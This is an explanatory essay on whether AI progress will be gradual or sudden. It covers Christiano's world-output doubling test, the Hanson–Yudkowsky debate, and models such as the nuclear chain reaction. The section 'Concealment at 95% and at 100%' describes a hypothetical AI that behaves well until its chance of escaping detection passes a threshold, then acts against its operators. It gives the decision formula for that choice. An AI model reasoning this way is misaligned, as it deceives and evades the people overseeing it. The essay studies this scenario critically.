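# Gradual or sudden AI progress: shared metrics, checkable predictions and the shell-game objection

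## The two forecasts and the first stated test, 2008–2018

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about what the world will look like on the way there, and two researchers have come to represent the two main views. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, holds the gradual view. He expects AI's usefulness and impact to rise steadily, so that weaker systems have large effects before the decisive ones arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, holds the sudden view. He thinks ordinary trends can hold until AI crosses a threshold, a level of some underlying quantity at which behaviour or impact changes in kind, and he expects abrupt change after that.

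Christiano and Yudkowsky both think AI could remake the world or end it, and much of their disagreement is about evidence. Christiano gives considerable weight to trend lines, which are curves fitted to past data and extended forward. Yudkowsky doubts that the thresholds that matter will show up on any curve people are plotting beforehand. If he is right, a long run of smooth progress is little reassurance, and it is hard to say what observation would count against his view.

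### What each view predicts

On the gradual view, AI systems that still fall short of people in many ways already do a large amount of valuable work in the years before takeoff. Economic growth rises above its historical range, and governments and companies can see that something unusual is happening. Takeoff continues these changes at a higher speed, and the world passes through rates of change between today's and the final ones.

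On the sudden view, the years before takeoff may look like any other years. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) describes a world in which conventional wisdom still puts transformative AI thirty years away when it arrives. In his account of Yudkowsky's position, AI then goes from human-like to unimaginably more capable in between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

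The two views differ much less about what comes afterwards. Christiano accepts that people will use powerful AI to develop better AI, and that runaway growth will follow. He disputes only that this will happen without a visible run-up. An observer who saw only the end state therefore could not tell which forecast had been right. The evidence has to come from earlier, while people can still affect the outcome.

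With a gradual takeoff, Alexander explains, people would have time to test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond, and bring governments on board, so they would not need to get every detail right in advance. But nobody would be in charge, and the outcome would depend on ordinary political and economic competition among many parties. With a sudden takeoff, researchers would have to prepare the technical safety work without any trial and error on the real system, but whoever had the first such system would control the whole process. So the more gradual a takeoff someone expects, the more sense it makes to invest in the ability to steer policy rather than in settling every technical question beforehand.

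A "gradual" takeoff could still come soon and happen quickly. Christiano called it a "slow takeoff", a term that has confused people ever since. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could take only a few years, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale. The LessWrong forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way away, when a gradual takeoff may well involve larger effects sooner. It proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

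### Why "gradual" needs a metric

"Gradual" describes the shape of a curve, which depends on the axes. Any quantity that always rises, however sharply, can be plotted as a straight line by relabeling the vertical axis so that each value carries the date on which the quantity reached it. If the quantity is y = f(t) and f is strictly increasing, then z = f⁻¹(y) equals t, so z rises by exactly one unit a year. Logarithmic graph paper, which turns constant percentage growth into a straight line, is a familiar example of changing the scale. Stretching a short part of the scale and squeezing the rest can also turn a straight line into a cliff.

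Alexander illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 points and triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal reporting an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Once researchers later find the right quantity to plot, they see that the rate of progress was the same all along.

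On a logarithmic axis, the two years are steps of about the same size, because 15/5 and 200/66 are both about 3. On an axis showing the AI's effects on the world, the first step doesn't show and the second is almost vertical. At a tripling a year, going from 15 to 66 takes about sixteen months, so someone watching the effects would have little more than a year between the unremarkable paper and the start of the transformation. Alexander offers the example on Yudkowsky's behalf to show how progress can be smooth in hindsight and still take everyone by surprise.

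Both graphs in the example are correct, so a person who predicts "gradual" or "sudden" AI progress but can choose the axis later has predicted nothing. To make a claim, the speaker has to name a metric first, a quantity with a stated way of measuring it. For the claim to bear on a disagreement, the metric should also be shared, meaning that both sides accept it as relevant in advance.

The same takeoff can be slow by one reasonable measure and fast by another. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, describes a case where the AI-driven part of the economy accelerates faster than the rest and eventually takes over, but has no major effect on the whole economy until AI is close to transformative. Such a takeoff might be slow in technology but fast in output. A later report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, instead measured takeoff speed by the time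 between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky had argued that AI progress would be sudden ten years before Christiano wrote about takeoff. In late 2008, he and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated at length in blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a scenario they nicknamed "foom". The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

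Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff use their tools to improve those same tools, keep the results to themselves, and plan a sudden takeover of the world economy. He asked what would make such a business plan believable. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could speed up their own improvement, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team never took over the economy, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be different.

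Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the most important part of the process, the human brain, unchanged. He argued that natural selection had produced increasingly complicated animals, but those animals had not redesigned natural selection, apart from rare events such as the evolution of sex. Humans had likewise produced more and more technology while their brains stayed the same. An AI able to rewrite its own code would change the system making the improvements, and there would then be no basis for extending a curve drawn from earlier history. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. Human engineers produced that trend by thinking at human speed, and he saw no reason for the doubling time to stay the same if minds running a million times faster took over the work.

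Most people would hardly call Hanson's view of growth gradualist. He counted perhaps four earlier transitions to a faster mode of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and inferred that another might come within a century, would take a few years at most, and would leave the economy doubling every week to a month. He found it implausible that one machine would cause this. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%. So in 2008 "gradual" meant largely that power would stay spread among many parties, whereas Christiano's later test concerns the growth of output. An economy that behaved as Hanson expected might pass or fail that test, depending on how output grew during the transition.

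Hanson and Yudkowsky made some attempts to test their forecasts. In their first discussion, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted known growth curves. Yudkowsky wrote that the idea surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that his view should yield numbers. He thought that for something truly new, the best one could do was picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the support strongly favored one side. He was willing to say "Things should speed up here", but not that a particular doubling time should halve.

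Hanson then tried to derive predictions about the past. He reasoned that if changes to the improving process itself matter most, the arrival of human culture should be a far bigger jump in growth than farming or industry. By his figures, the three jumps were similar in size. But Hanson was measuring population and resource use, and Yudkowsky had already objected to graphs of that kind. He said the right graph had "optimization power in versus optimized product out", with no time axis. By optimization power he meant the capacity of a process such as evolution or human thought to hit on improbably good designs. His objection may have been sound, but it moved the dispute from quantities with rough data to one that nobody could measure.

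Waiting would not have settled the disagreement either, as it stood at the end of 2008. Hanson had written down rough probabilities for himself and, as a guess, for Yudkowsky, which is more than most such debates produce. But the two men had no date, no measure of "nearly powerless", and no intermediate event on which they expected to differ. Yudkowsky later described a related problem with historical analogies in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. If his forecast came true, he observed, people would say that AI had resembled the origin of life and not the invention of agriculture, and if Hanson's came true they would say the reverse. He preferred to reason about causes and accept "weak, vague predictions", which is an honest position but leaves a critic very little to check.

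### Christiano's criterion

By 2018 Christiano was the leading defender of the gradual view. In his essay "Takeoff Speeds" he proposed a test based on published statistics. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the periods could overlap, the prediction would be almost impossible to get wrong. Any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which it also at least doubles, provided output did not shrink in the other three years.

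If output doubles in n years at a constant annual growth rate g, then (1 + g)ⁿ = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. The companion pair of eight and two years corresponds to about 9% and 41%. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 25 years. The prediction is therefore that before the economy grows at 100% a year, it will spend about four years growing at something like 19% on average, more than six times the present rate.

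Two invented paths both start at an index of 100 after a long period of 3% growth and reach 100% growth in the seventh year.

| Year | Growth, path A | Output, path A | Growth, path B | Output, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 15% | 127 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 152 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 25% | 190 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 35% | 256 | 8% | 125 |
| 6 | 60% | 410 | 15% | 144 |
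| 7 | 100% | 820 | 100% | 288 |

Path A passes because output grows by a factor of 2.3 in four years, from 110 at the end of year 1 to 256 at the end of year 5, before the first one-year doubling in year 7. Path B fails because output grows by only 36% in total over years 3 to 6, its best four years before the jump. Growth on path B does accelerate every year from year 3 on, and someone looking back could call years 5 and 6 a warning, but a smaller one than Christiano predicts.

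The table also shows why a "slow" takeoff can mean more change sooner. At the end of year 6, the economy on path A is nearly three times as large as on path B. Even on path A, though, people have only a few years between the first unusual growth figures and an economy that doubles annually.

Using a doubling as the event also helps with the problem of axes. Doubling times stay the same if the unit changes, say from dollars to euros at a fixed rate, so neither side can gain by choosing a different unit. They would change if someone measured the logarithm of output, or "impact" on a scale of their own, but the criterion rules this out by naming the quantity.

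The research group AI Impacts compared the test with the historical record in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). Using estimates of world output going back to prehistory, it looked for cases in which output doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years or fewer, and found two. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. All growth since 3,000 BC, including the Industrial Revolution, fits Christiano's pattern.

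This gives the gradual view a favourable base rate (how often something has happened in comparable cases), but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The early estimates are sparse, as AI Impacts acknowledge for the older of the two exceptions, and a gap of several thousand years between data points can hide a doubling or create a false one. The older exception is more awkward for Christiano because it coincides with one of the very few changes in human history that anyone would compare to the arrival of machine intelligence.

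### Why Christiano expects a warning

Christiano bases the prediction on two claims. A slightly worse version of a valuable thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, someone will make the worse version first. The slightly worse version is also usually almost as valuable. An AI that could make the economy grow by 100% a year should therefore be preceded by a weaker system, containing much of the same technology, that makes the economy grow by, for example, 50%. He expects the two systems to arrive years apart.

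Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, which was Yudkowsky's main argument in 2008. He says that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Mediocre AI will already speed up research somewhat, so the feedback that Yudkowsky describes should start weakly and build up. Christiano thus grants Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion and disputes only that it would come without a period of slower acceleration first.

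The first part of the argument is hard to deny where many well-funded groups compete to build the same thing. The argument depends mostly on the second part, which can fail. An aircraft with most of the parts it needs may still be unable to fly, which makes it useless as transport. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule, since a weak chain reaction is of little use as a bomb. He also thought the best argument against his view was the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains but vastly different effects on the world. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will work directly on usefulness and will not overlook easy improvements.

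The argument supports a strong expectation about commercial technologies in general. Applying it to AI also requires believing that a somewhat weaker general AI is more like a somewhat slower ship than like a bomb that fails to go off. Christiano believes this, but according to Alexander, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that other people can check must specify the quantity, the date by which or period in which something will happen to it, the probability the forecaster assigns, and who decides what happened if the evidence is unclear. If any of these is vague, the forecaster can avoid being proved wrong. For example, someone who predicts "large economic effects" can argue about which quantity was meant, and someone who gives no date can always ask for more time. A forecaster who doesn't know the date can spread the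 probability over a range of years.

Measured against this list, Christiano's criterion was a large improvement on the exchanges of 2008. It names the quantity and fixes the order of two events, and he has attached a rough probability to his view. But he set no deadline and named no judge to choose between competing estimates of world output. The timing is a greater weakness, because the prediction can be proved wrong only when output doubles within a year, and by then it would be too late to prepare. A four-year doubling, by contrast, would be striking and visible fairly early. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he expected the world to end before any such four-year doubling appeared in the statistics, and other critics objected to world output as a metric altogether.

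When two people have put probabilities on the same outcome, the likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how far the result favours one of them. It is the probability one person gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave to it. If one person gave an event 10% and the other gave it 1%, and it happens, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the first.

Those are roughly the figures from 2008, taking Hanson's "less than 1%" as 1% and the "over 10%" he attributed to Yudkowsky as 10%. If the event does not happen, the ratio is 99% to 90%, which favours Hanson by only 1.1 to 1. But "over 10%" is only a lower bound, and Yudkowsky described a local hard takeoff as his prediction in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. If his real figure had been 80%, the same non-event would favour Hanson by about 5 to 1. Without a number from Yudkowsky himself, an onlooker cannot say how much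 it should count against him if no such AI appears.

Christiano's one-in-three probability of a fast takeoff has a similar effect on his own test, assuming he means a takeoff that fails the criterion. If the economy goes straight from ordinary growth to doubling in a year, he will have given that outcome a probability of about a third, so even an opponent who was certain of it would be ahead by only 3 to 1. If a four-year doubling comes first, he will have given that two-thirds, and an opponent who gave it 5% would be behind by about 13 to 1. The confident forecaster therefore has much more to lose from the test than the hedged one, provided the confident forecaster is willing to state a probability.

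## Whether decisive thresholds show on a trend line, September 2021

Christiano's criterion assumes that AI systems just short of the decisive ones will already be changing the economy. Yudkowsky disputed that assumption in September 2021. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had asked him to respond to "Takeoff Speeds", and on 14 September Yudkowsky objected to one passage after another in an online chat. Christiano joined him that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. They resumed the following week.

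Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come before stronger ones. Whatever happens, he wrote, someone will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. He also expected some part of the process to be continuous, but he objected that nobody might be plotting that part, or that it might make no practical difference until the end.

### From 95% of the technology to 10% of the impact

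Christiano inferred that a slightly worse AI would bring nearly the same growth and military power, a step Yudkowsky called "massively invalid". A precursor, meaning an earlier and weaker system, might have nineteen of the twenty insights behind a later system and so, in a sense, 95% of its technology. It need not have 95% of the later system's ability, and it may not have even 10% of its effect on the world.

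How much the last insight matters depends on how the parts combine. If each of twenty parts adds an equal share of the output, nineteen of them give 95%. If their contributions multiply, as in a machine where every part has to work, one missing part reduces the output to zero. Even if all twenty are present, when each works at 95% of its full performance the output is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the maximum. Christiano's expectation fits systems where the contributions mostly add, and Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was more like the machine that needs every part.

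Yudkowsky had trouble thinking of any clear case in which a precursor with 95% of the ideas had even a tenth of the impact, and he listed several in which it did not. These cases can show that Christiano's inference sometimes fails, but not that it will fail for AI. Yudkowsky was aware of this, and said he was describing possibilities that nothing had ruled out. He complained that readers tended to treat each one as the scenario his whole view depended on. The cases still have to resemble AI to carry much weight, and some resemble it more closely than others.

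Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer of 1903, but none that flew and was just 80% slower. This is true of powered flight, although the brothers had flown gliders for three seasons. The Flyer had almost no practical value, and its longest flight on the first day lasted 59 seconds. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and that flying turned from an invention into an industry along the way. He thought their low value at first also explained why so few people had been working on them. A graph of whether a powered machine can fly jumps in 1903, while a graph of passengers or freight stays near zero for years and then climbs.

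Bitcoin has a similar history. Yudkowsky pointed out that no earlier paper had all but one of the ideas of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and led to a currency with a tenth of the transactions a year sooner. Yet Bitcoin started in 2009 with hardly any users, and its market value did not pass a trillion dollars until 2021. Both inventions went sharply from not working to working, but their effect on the world grew over a decade or more because people had to improve and adopt them. Yudkowsky's decisive AI would not need anyone to adopt it, so the two cases are poor evidence that its impact would be gradual, but they are not examples of sudden impact either.

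His example from AI research was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Little in AlphaGo was new if you count every component, down to matrix multiplication, yet it broke the trend in Go. Christiano first thought the break was modest, then calculated it in more detail. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By DeepMind's figures, its strongest later version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken sixteen years at the old rate but took about five, which put the program eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for additional hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences at the top, Christiano settled on about ten years.

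A jump measured by the years of earlier progress it equals is called a discontinuity, and ten years is a large one. Christiano attributed the jump in Go to the small size of the field, where individual programmers had set the record until a large laboratory arrived with far more money and staff. He did not expect a similar jump in technologies where many companies already invest heavily, and he expected the technologies that lead to powerful AI to be among those.

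### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky relied most on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which Christiano had already named as the best argument against his own view. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the technology in a human brain and nowhere near 10% of the impact. Christiano had answered that evolution, unlike AI companies, was not selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why evolution was not selecting for a jump in ability, but not why such a jump was possible. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. It shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. He concluded that some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must make it enormously more general, whatever evolution was selecting for at the time.

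This is a strong argument that such designs exist. It is weaker as a forecast, because AI developers might find less general but still very profitable designs years earlier. Yudkowsky allowed for that, writing that training on huge datasets had opened another route into some domains and that progress along it might be smoother. He objected to treating this as the default when nobody had described what the intermediate AI would be like, or why it would take years to get from there to a more general one.

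It is also uncertain how much of the human advantage comes from the brain. Some readers of the exchange preferred the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation. He argues that individual humans without the knowledge passed down to them are not much more intelligent than apes, and that people dominate the planet because they can accumulate knowledge over generations. On his account, gaining a little of this ability matters far more than slightly improving it afterwards. One reader concluded that an AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would become an important part of the human economy rather than set up a rival civilisation within minutes. Another replied that most limits on human learning are biological, since people sleep, age and die, and cannot copy a trained brain. A computer program would have none of these limits, so a single system might accumulate as much knowledge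 as a human civilisation.

The comparison with human evolution doesn't directly indicate timing either. Yudkowsky observed that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on an evolutionary scale. He translated this into AI going from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or perhaps an hour. This assumes that engineers' time shrinks in the same proportion as evolutionary time. Nothing in hominid history supports that assumption, and a different one would turn the month into years.

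### Concealment at 95% and at 100%

Another of Yudkowsky's cases has no historical parallel. He wrote that before there is an AI that can act while hiding its purposes completely from its operators, there will be one that can hide 95% of them, though perhaps only two hours earlier. The weaker AI will do nothing, to avoid being caught. The stronger one will act, so behaviour will change suddenly even though ability has risen smoothly.

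Suppose an AI gains G if it takes a harmful action undetected and loses L if its operators notice and shut it down, and let c be its chance of escaping notice. The AI expects to gain from acting when cG > (1 − c)L, which means c > L/(G + L). If L is nineteen times G, the threshold is 95%. The AI would then behave well at c = 94% and act at 96%, so a graph of harmful actions would stay at zero until c passed the threshold.

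Yudkowsky added that the earlier signs might even be comforting. A weaker AI that partly understood the situation would avoid some actions because operators would disapprove, and he expected most operators to be pleased with how well it behaved.

However, the change is this sharp only if there is a single AI and it estimates its own chances correctly. If many systems were in use and many of their estimates were wrong, some would act too early and fail visibly. A count of harmful actions would give no warning, but researchers could directly test the ability to conceal, and they would see c rise before it reached the threshold. Yudkowsky's example is a good objection to relying on the metrics people would naturally watch, but researchers could in principle answer it by choosing a better metric.

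### World output until the end

Yudkowsky thought the same problem affected world output, the metric in Christiano's criterion. The essay described the sudden view as growth accelerating from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said this was not his view at all. He expected growth to stay at its ordinary rate and then everyone to die within seconds, with no spectacular growth to record.

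World output is the total of many activities, which often depend on each other. If an industry that makes up 5% of the economy doubles its output over five years, it adds about one percentage point a year to growth. Even that may not happen if suppliers or customers cannot keep up. Yudkowsky inferred that total output usually returns to its trend after a disturbance. An AI that builds its own molecular machinery could depart from that trend entirely, and nothing in the economy would bring it back.

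He also thought that economic growth depends more on regulation than on technology. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait far longer for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to economic output. Perfect machine translation would not remove barriers to trade or migration, and robots that build houses would need the same planning permission as human builders. In his example, the company that ends the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years later.

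Christiano thought this underestimated how much of the economy is open to improvement, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He said some governments might refuse to let these expand, but thought it unlikely that all would. He also argued that if prototypes could come out of nowhere and end the world, others should come out of nowhere and earn $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison, arguing that a product that earns money has to get past regulators and customers.

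Christiano called this his main update from the conversation. Revenue had been the one general way to tell which AI systems mattered, and on Yudkowsky's view it could stay unimpressive until the last moment. This also made it harder for the two to find something to bet on that night. If Yudkowsky is right about output, both men's forecasts are for ordinary growth for now, and another year of it gives an onlooker almost no reason to move towards either view. A four-year doubling of the economy would count against Yudkowsky's view, because he plainly does not expect one.

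They also disagreed about where the decisive system would come from. Christiano expected companies to invest enormous sums in all the relevant technologies, so that no laboratory could get far ahead by finding a cheap route that others had missed. Yudkowsky said that important prototypes often appear outside the mainstream of a large field. The Wright Flyer accounted for a tiny part of spending on transport, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of spending on military research. In his view, Christiano's forecast described a world without secrets, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of things that can be known but that few people know yet. Yudkowsky granted that AI might be a field without secrets, as some mature manufacturing industries are, but he saw no reason to assume it.

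Christiano's reply applied to a field of any size. He said that whatever the last prototype does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. If the prototype can transform itself beyond recognition in a day, he argued, then a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have started the takeoff.

### When AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano applied this reasoning to AI research as a whole, where AI systems contribute a growing share of the work. He focused on the crossover point, when AI contributes as much as humans to further AI progress. He argued that AI would be about as fast as people when it overtook them. If people alone need about a year to double what AI can do, then at the crossover point AI alone would also need about a year, and the two together would need about six months.

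The pace at the crossover therefore resembles the pace just before. Suppose the human contribution stays at 1 unit a year and AI's contribution doubles annually. Total annual progress is 1.25 units two years before the crossover, 1.5 units one year before and 2 units at the crossover. People would notice progress speeding up, and it would continue to do so, but there would be no leap. Christiano asked why anyone should expect AI to overtake humans only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, since it would have been able to double them in a year well before that.

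Yudkowsky responded by asking when in prehistory hominid intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Christiano believed there had been such a point, and later said that culture took over from biological evolution at roughly the time when the two worked at comparable speeds. Yudkowsky disagreed and also doubted that "the pace of AI progress" was a quantity at all. When Christiano asked whether one could compare AI systems in 2021 and 2022 and speak of a rate, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task was falling, or how quickly the quality of results was rising for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant.

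Even with an agreed axis, AI's contribution could rise continuously past the human contribution without staying near it for long. Going from a tenth of the human contribution to ten times as much takes 6.6 years if AI's contribution doubles every year, but 6.6 days if it doubles every day. Christiano expects years because people do most of the work of improving AI until the crossover, so AI's contribution should grow at about the speed at which human research normally produces results. This reasoning is convincing if many ordinary improvements add up to the ability to do research, but it fails if that ability depends on one missing component.

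One reader compared Yudkowsky's idea of AI to a steam locomotive with no pistons. People can push it along at one kilometre an hour, and once somebody fits the pistons it accelerates to a hundred, without ever travelling steadily at twenty. Another reader objected that steam engines did not develop like this. Thomas Savery's and Thomas Newcomen's early engines were inefficient pumps, and many improvements were needed before an engine could move its own weight. A third, speaking for Yudkowsky, answered that early versions of any technology are poor compared with later ones, but that the effect of the first version depends on the technology. The first nuclear bombs, for example, were crude but still destroyed cities.

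Christiano thought an abrupt takeoff very likely in one case, where people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started. His prediction of gradual progress applies when people use each improvement as it becomes available.

The post *continuous takeoff is a bad name* treats both views as forecasts about discrete steps. Christiano expects frequent small insights, and Yudkowsky expects rare large ones. The post suggests modelling each view as a Poisson process, in which insights come at random times but at a fixed average rate. Suppose, for illustration, that large insights come once every five years on average. The chance of seeing none in a given five-year period is e⁻¹, or 37%. If the gradual view makes such a period practically certain, observing one favours that view by only about 2.7 to 1. On this model, a few years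 of smooth progress are some evidence against Yudkowsky's view, but they should not settle the question.

### Continuous and still fast

Christiano's own forecast ends with rapid progress. In the chat, he imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again within six months, and again within three. The schedule below starts with a doubling that takes twelve months.

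| Doubling | Time it takes | Month in which it ends | Speed of research compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 | 2× |
| 2nd | 6 months | 18 | 4× |
| 3rd | 3 months | 21 | 8× |
| 4th | 6.5 weeks | 22.5 | 16× |
| 5th | 3 weeks | 23.25 | 32× |
| 10th | 17 hours | 23.98 | 1,024× |

The doubling times add up to 12 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 24 months. If x is the speed of research compared with the start and t is the time in months, the points lie on the curve x = 24/(24 − t), which has no break before month 24. The formula gives an infinite speed at month 24, so in reality a physical or economic limit would have to take effect first.

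The first doubling, which only makes research twice as fast, takes one of the two years. Someone who waits for an eightfold speed-up before taking the forecast seriously has three months left. Christiano's view therefore implies that there will be some warning, but not necessarily a long one. Progress can be mathematically continuous and still be too fast for governments to follow.

### A straight line that becomes an exponential

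After a transcript of the later conversations appeared, a commenter complained that Christiano kept insisting on continuous change and Yudkowsky on discrete events, as if these were opposites. Water on a steady flame warms until it boils, then stays at the same temperature while the heat turns it into steam, so continuous heating takes it through distinct phases.

The commenter proposed a simple model in which AI improves for two reasons: people work on it at a steady rate, and AI contributes in proportion to how good it already is. With A for the quality of AI, h for the human contribution and r for the strength of self-improvement, the equation is

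dA/dt = h + rA.

If A starts at zero, the solution is A(t) = (h/r)(eʳᵗ − 1). While rt is small, eʳᵗ − 1 is close to rt, so A is close to ht, a straight line whose slope is the human contribution. When rt is large, the −1 is negligible and A grows exponentially. The two contributions are equal when A = h/r, at t = (ln 2)/r, and the total rate of progress is then 2h, twice the human rate.

With h = 1 unit a year and r = 0.1, the crossover comes after 6.9 years.

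| Year | A if only humans contribute | A in the model | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 6.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 64 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 191 | 20.1 |

A straight line fitted to the first three years would be off by a factor of three in year 20 and six in year 30. Nothing special happens at the crossover, though, and a careful observer could see the curve bending before then.

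Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model and that he should have brought such models up himself, but he did not think it helped Yudkowsky. Christiano's claim about the crossover holds in this model, because AI takes over while progress is still close to the earlier human pace. In his own models growth is faster, going from exponential to hyperbolic, like the schedule of halving times. He expected human researchers alone to double AI's efficiency about once a year, with a doubling every six months once AI did most of the work and further acceleration from there. He could also imagine models in which AI went quickly from much slower than humans to much faster, for example because of various frictions, and he had wanted Yudkowsky to provide one.

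### The chain reaction

Christiano claimed that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement, and Yudkowsky replied that simple continuous models do not behave like that. His analogy, which has an exact mathematical form, was a nuclear chain reaction, where there is a "very huge gap" in behaviour between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Suppose a source also adds S neutrons every generation, so that a generation of N neutrons is followed by one of kN + S. When k is below 1, the population settles where N = kN + S, or N = S/(1 − k). This is 10 times S for k = 0.9, 100 times for 0.99 and 1,000 times for 0.999. When k is above 1, there is no such level. At k = 1.001, the population eventually doubles about every 693 generations (ln 2/ln 1.001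 ≈ 693) until something else stops it.

This is the commenter's equation in discrete steps, with S in place of h and k − 1 in place of r. The commenter's model assumes that r is always positive, so AI always contributes to its own growth and the only question is when that becomes noticeable. In the chain reaction, r starts below zero and crosses it. If AI research works like the commenter's model, Christiano's crossover argument describes it well. If it works like the chain reaction, long-run behaviour changes completely when r crosses zero, and a tiny change in r can be enough to cause this.

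But the gap takes time to open. Starting from zero, the neutron populations on either side of the threshold grow as follows, in multiples of the source.

| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 22 million |

After 100 generations the two differ by about a tenth, and an observer with a noisy counter could not tell them apart. So the analogy supports Yudkowsky on the importance of the threshold but does not show that takeoff must be fast. The speed depends on how long a generation lasts and how far k is past the threshold. Another commenter pointed out a different flaw in the analogy. In a pile, the material determines k, and the multiplying neutrons do not change it. An AI that improves itself may also get better at making the next improvement, which would raise k as the reaction proceeds and make growth faster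 than exponential.

### Chicago Pile-1

Earlier the same evening, Yudkowsky wrote that there was of course an almost critical nuclear pile one hour before the first critical one. The physicists who built the pile had much more than an hour's warning.

Enrico Fermi's group had been estimating k from smaller piles since 1941. The first, at Columbia University, indicated that k would be about 0.87 in an infinitely large pile of the same composition. Better designs and purer materials raised that figure over the following year. In November 1942 the group began stacking graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. With each new layer, fewer neutrons escaped and k rose, and the team measured the neutron intensity as the pile grew.

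A plain graph of those measurements would have been hard to extrapolate. The population, S/(1 − k), rises slowly at first and then more and more steeply, and it is impossible to judge by eye where it becomes infinite. But its inverse, (1 − k)/S, falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero when k = 1.

| k | Neutrons, as a multiple of the source | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
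| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | no limit | 0 |

Fermi's team plotted a quantity of this kind, the inverse of the count rate corrected for the changing size of the pile, against the number of layers. Extending the curve to zero showed how many layers they needed. On the afternoon of 1 December they agreed to stop at the 57th layer, and the crew finished it that night with the control rods in place. The next afternoon the physicists pulled out the last rod in stages, and Fermi predicted each time where the count would level off. After the final stage, the count kept rising.

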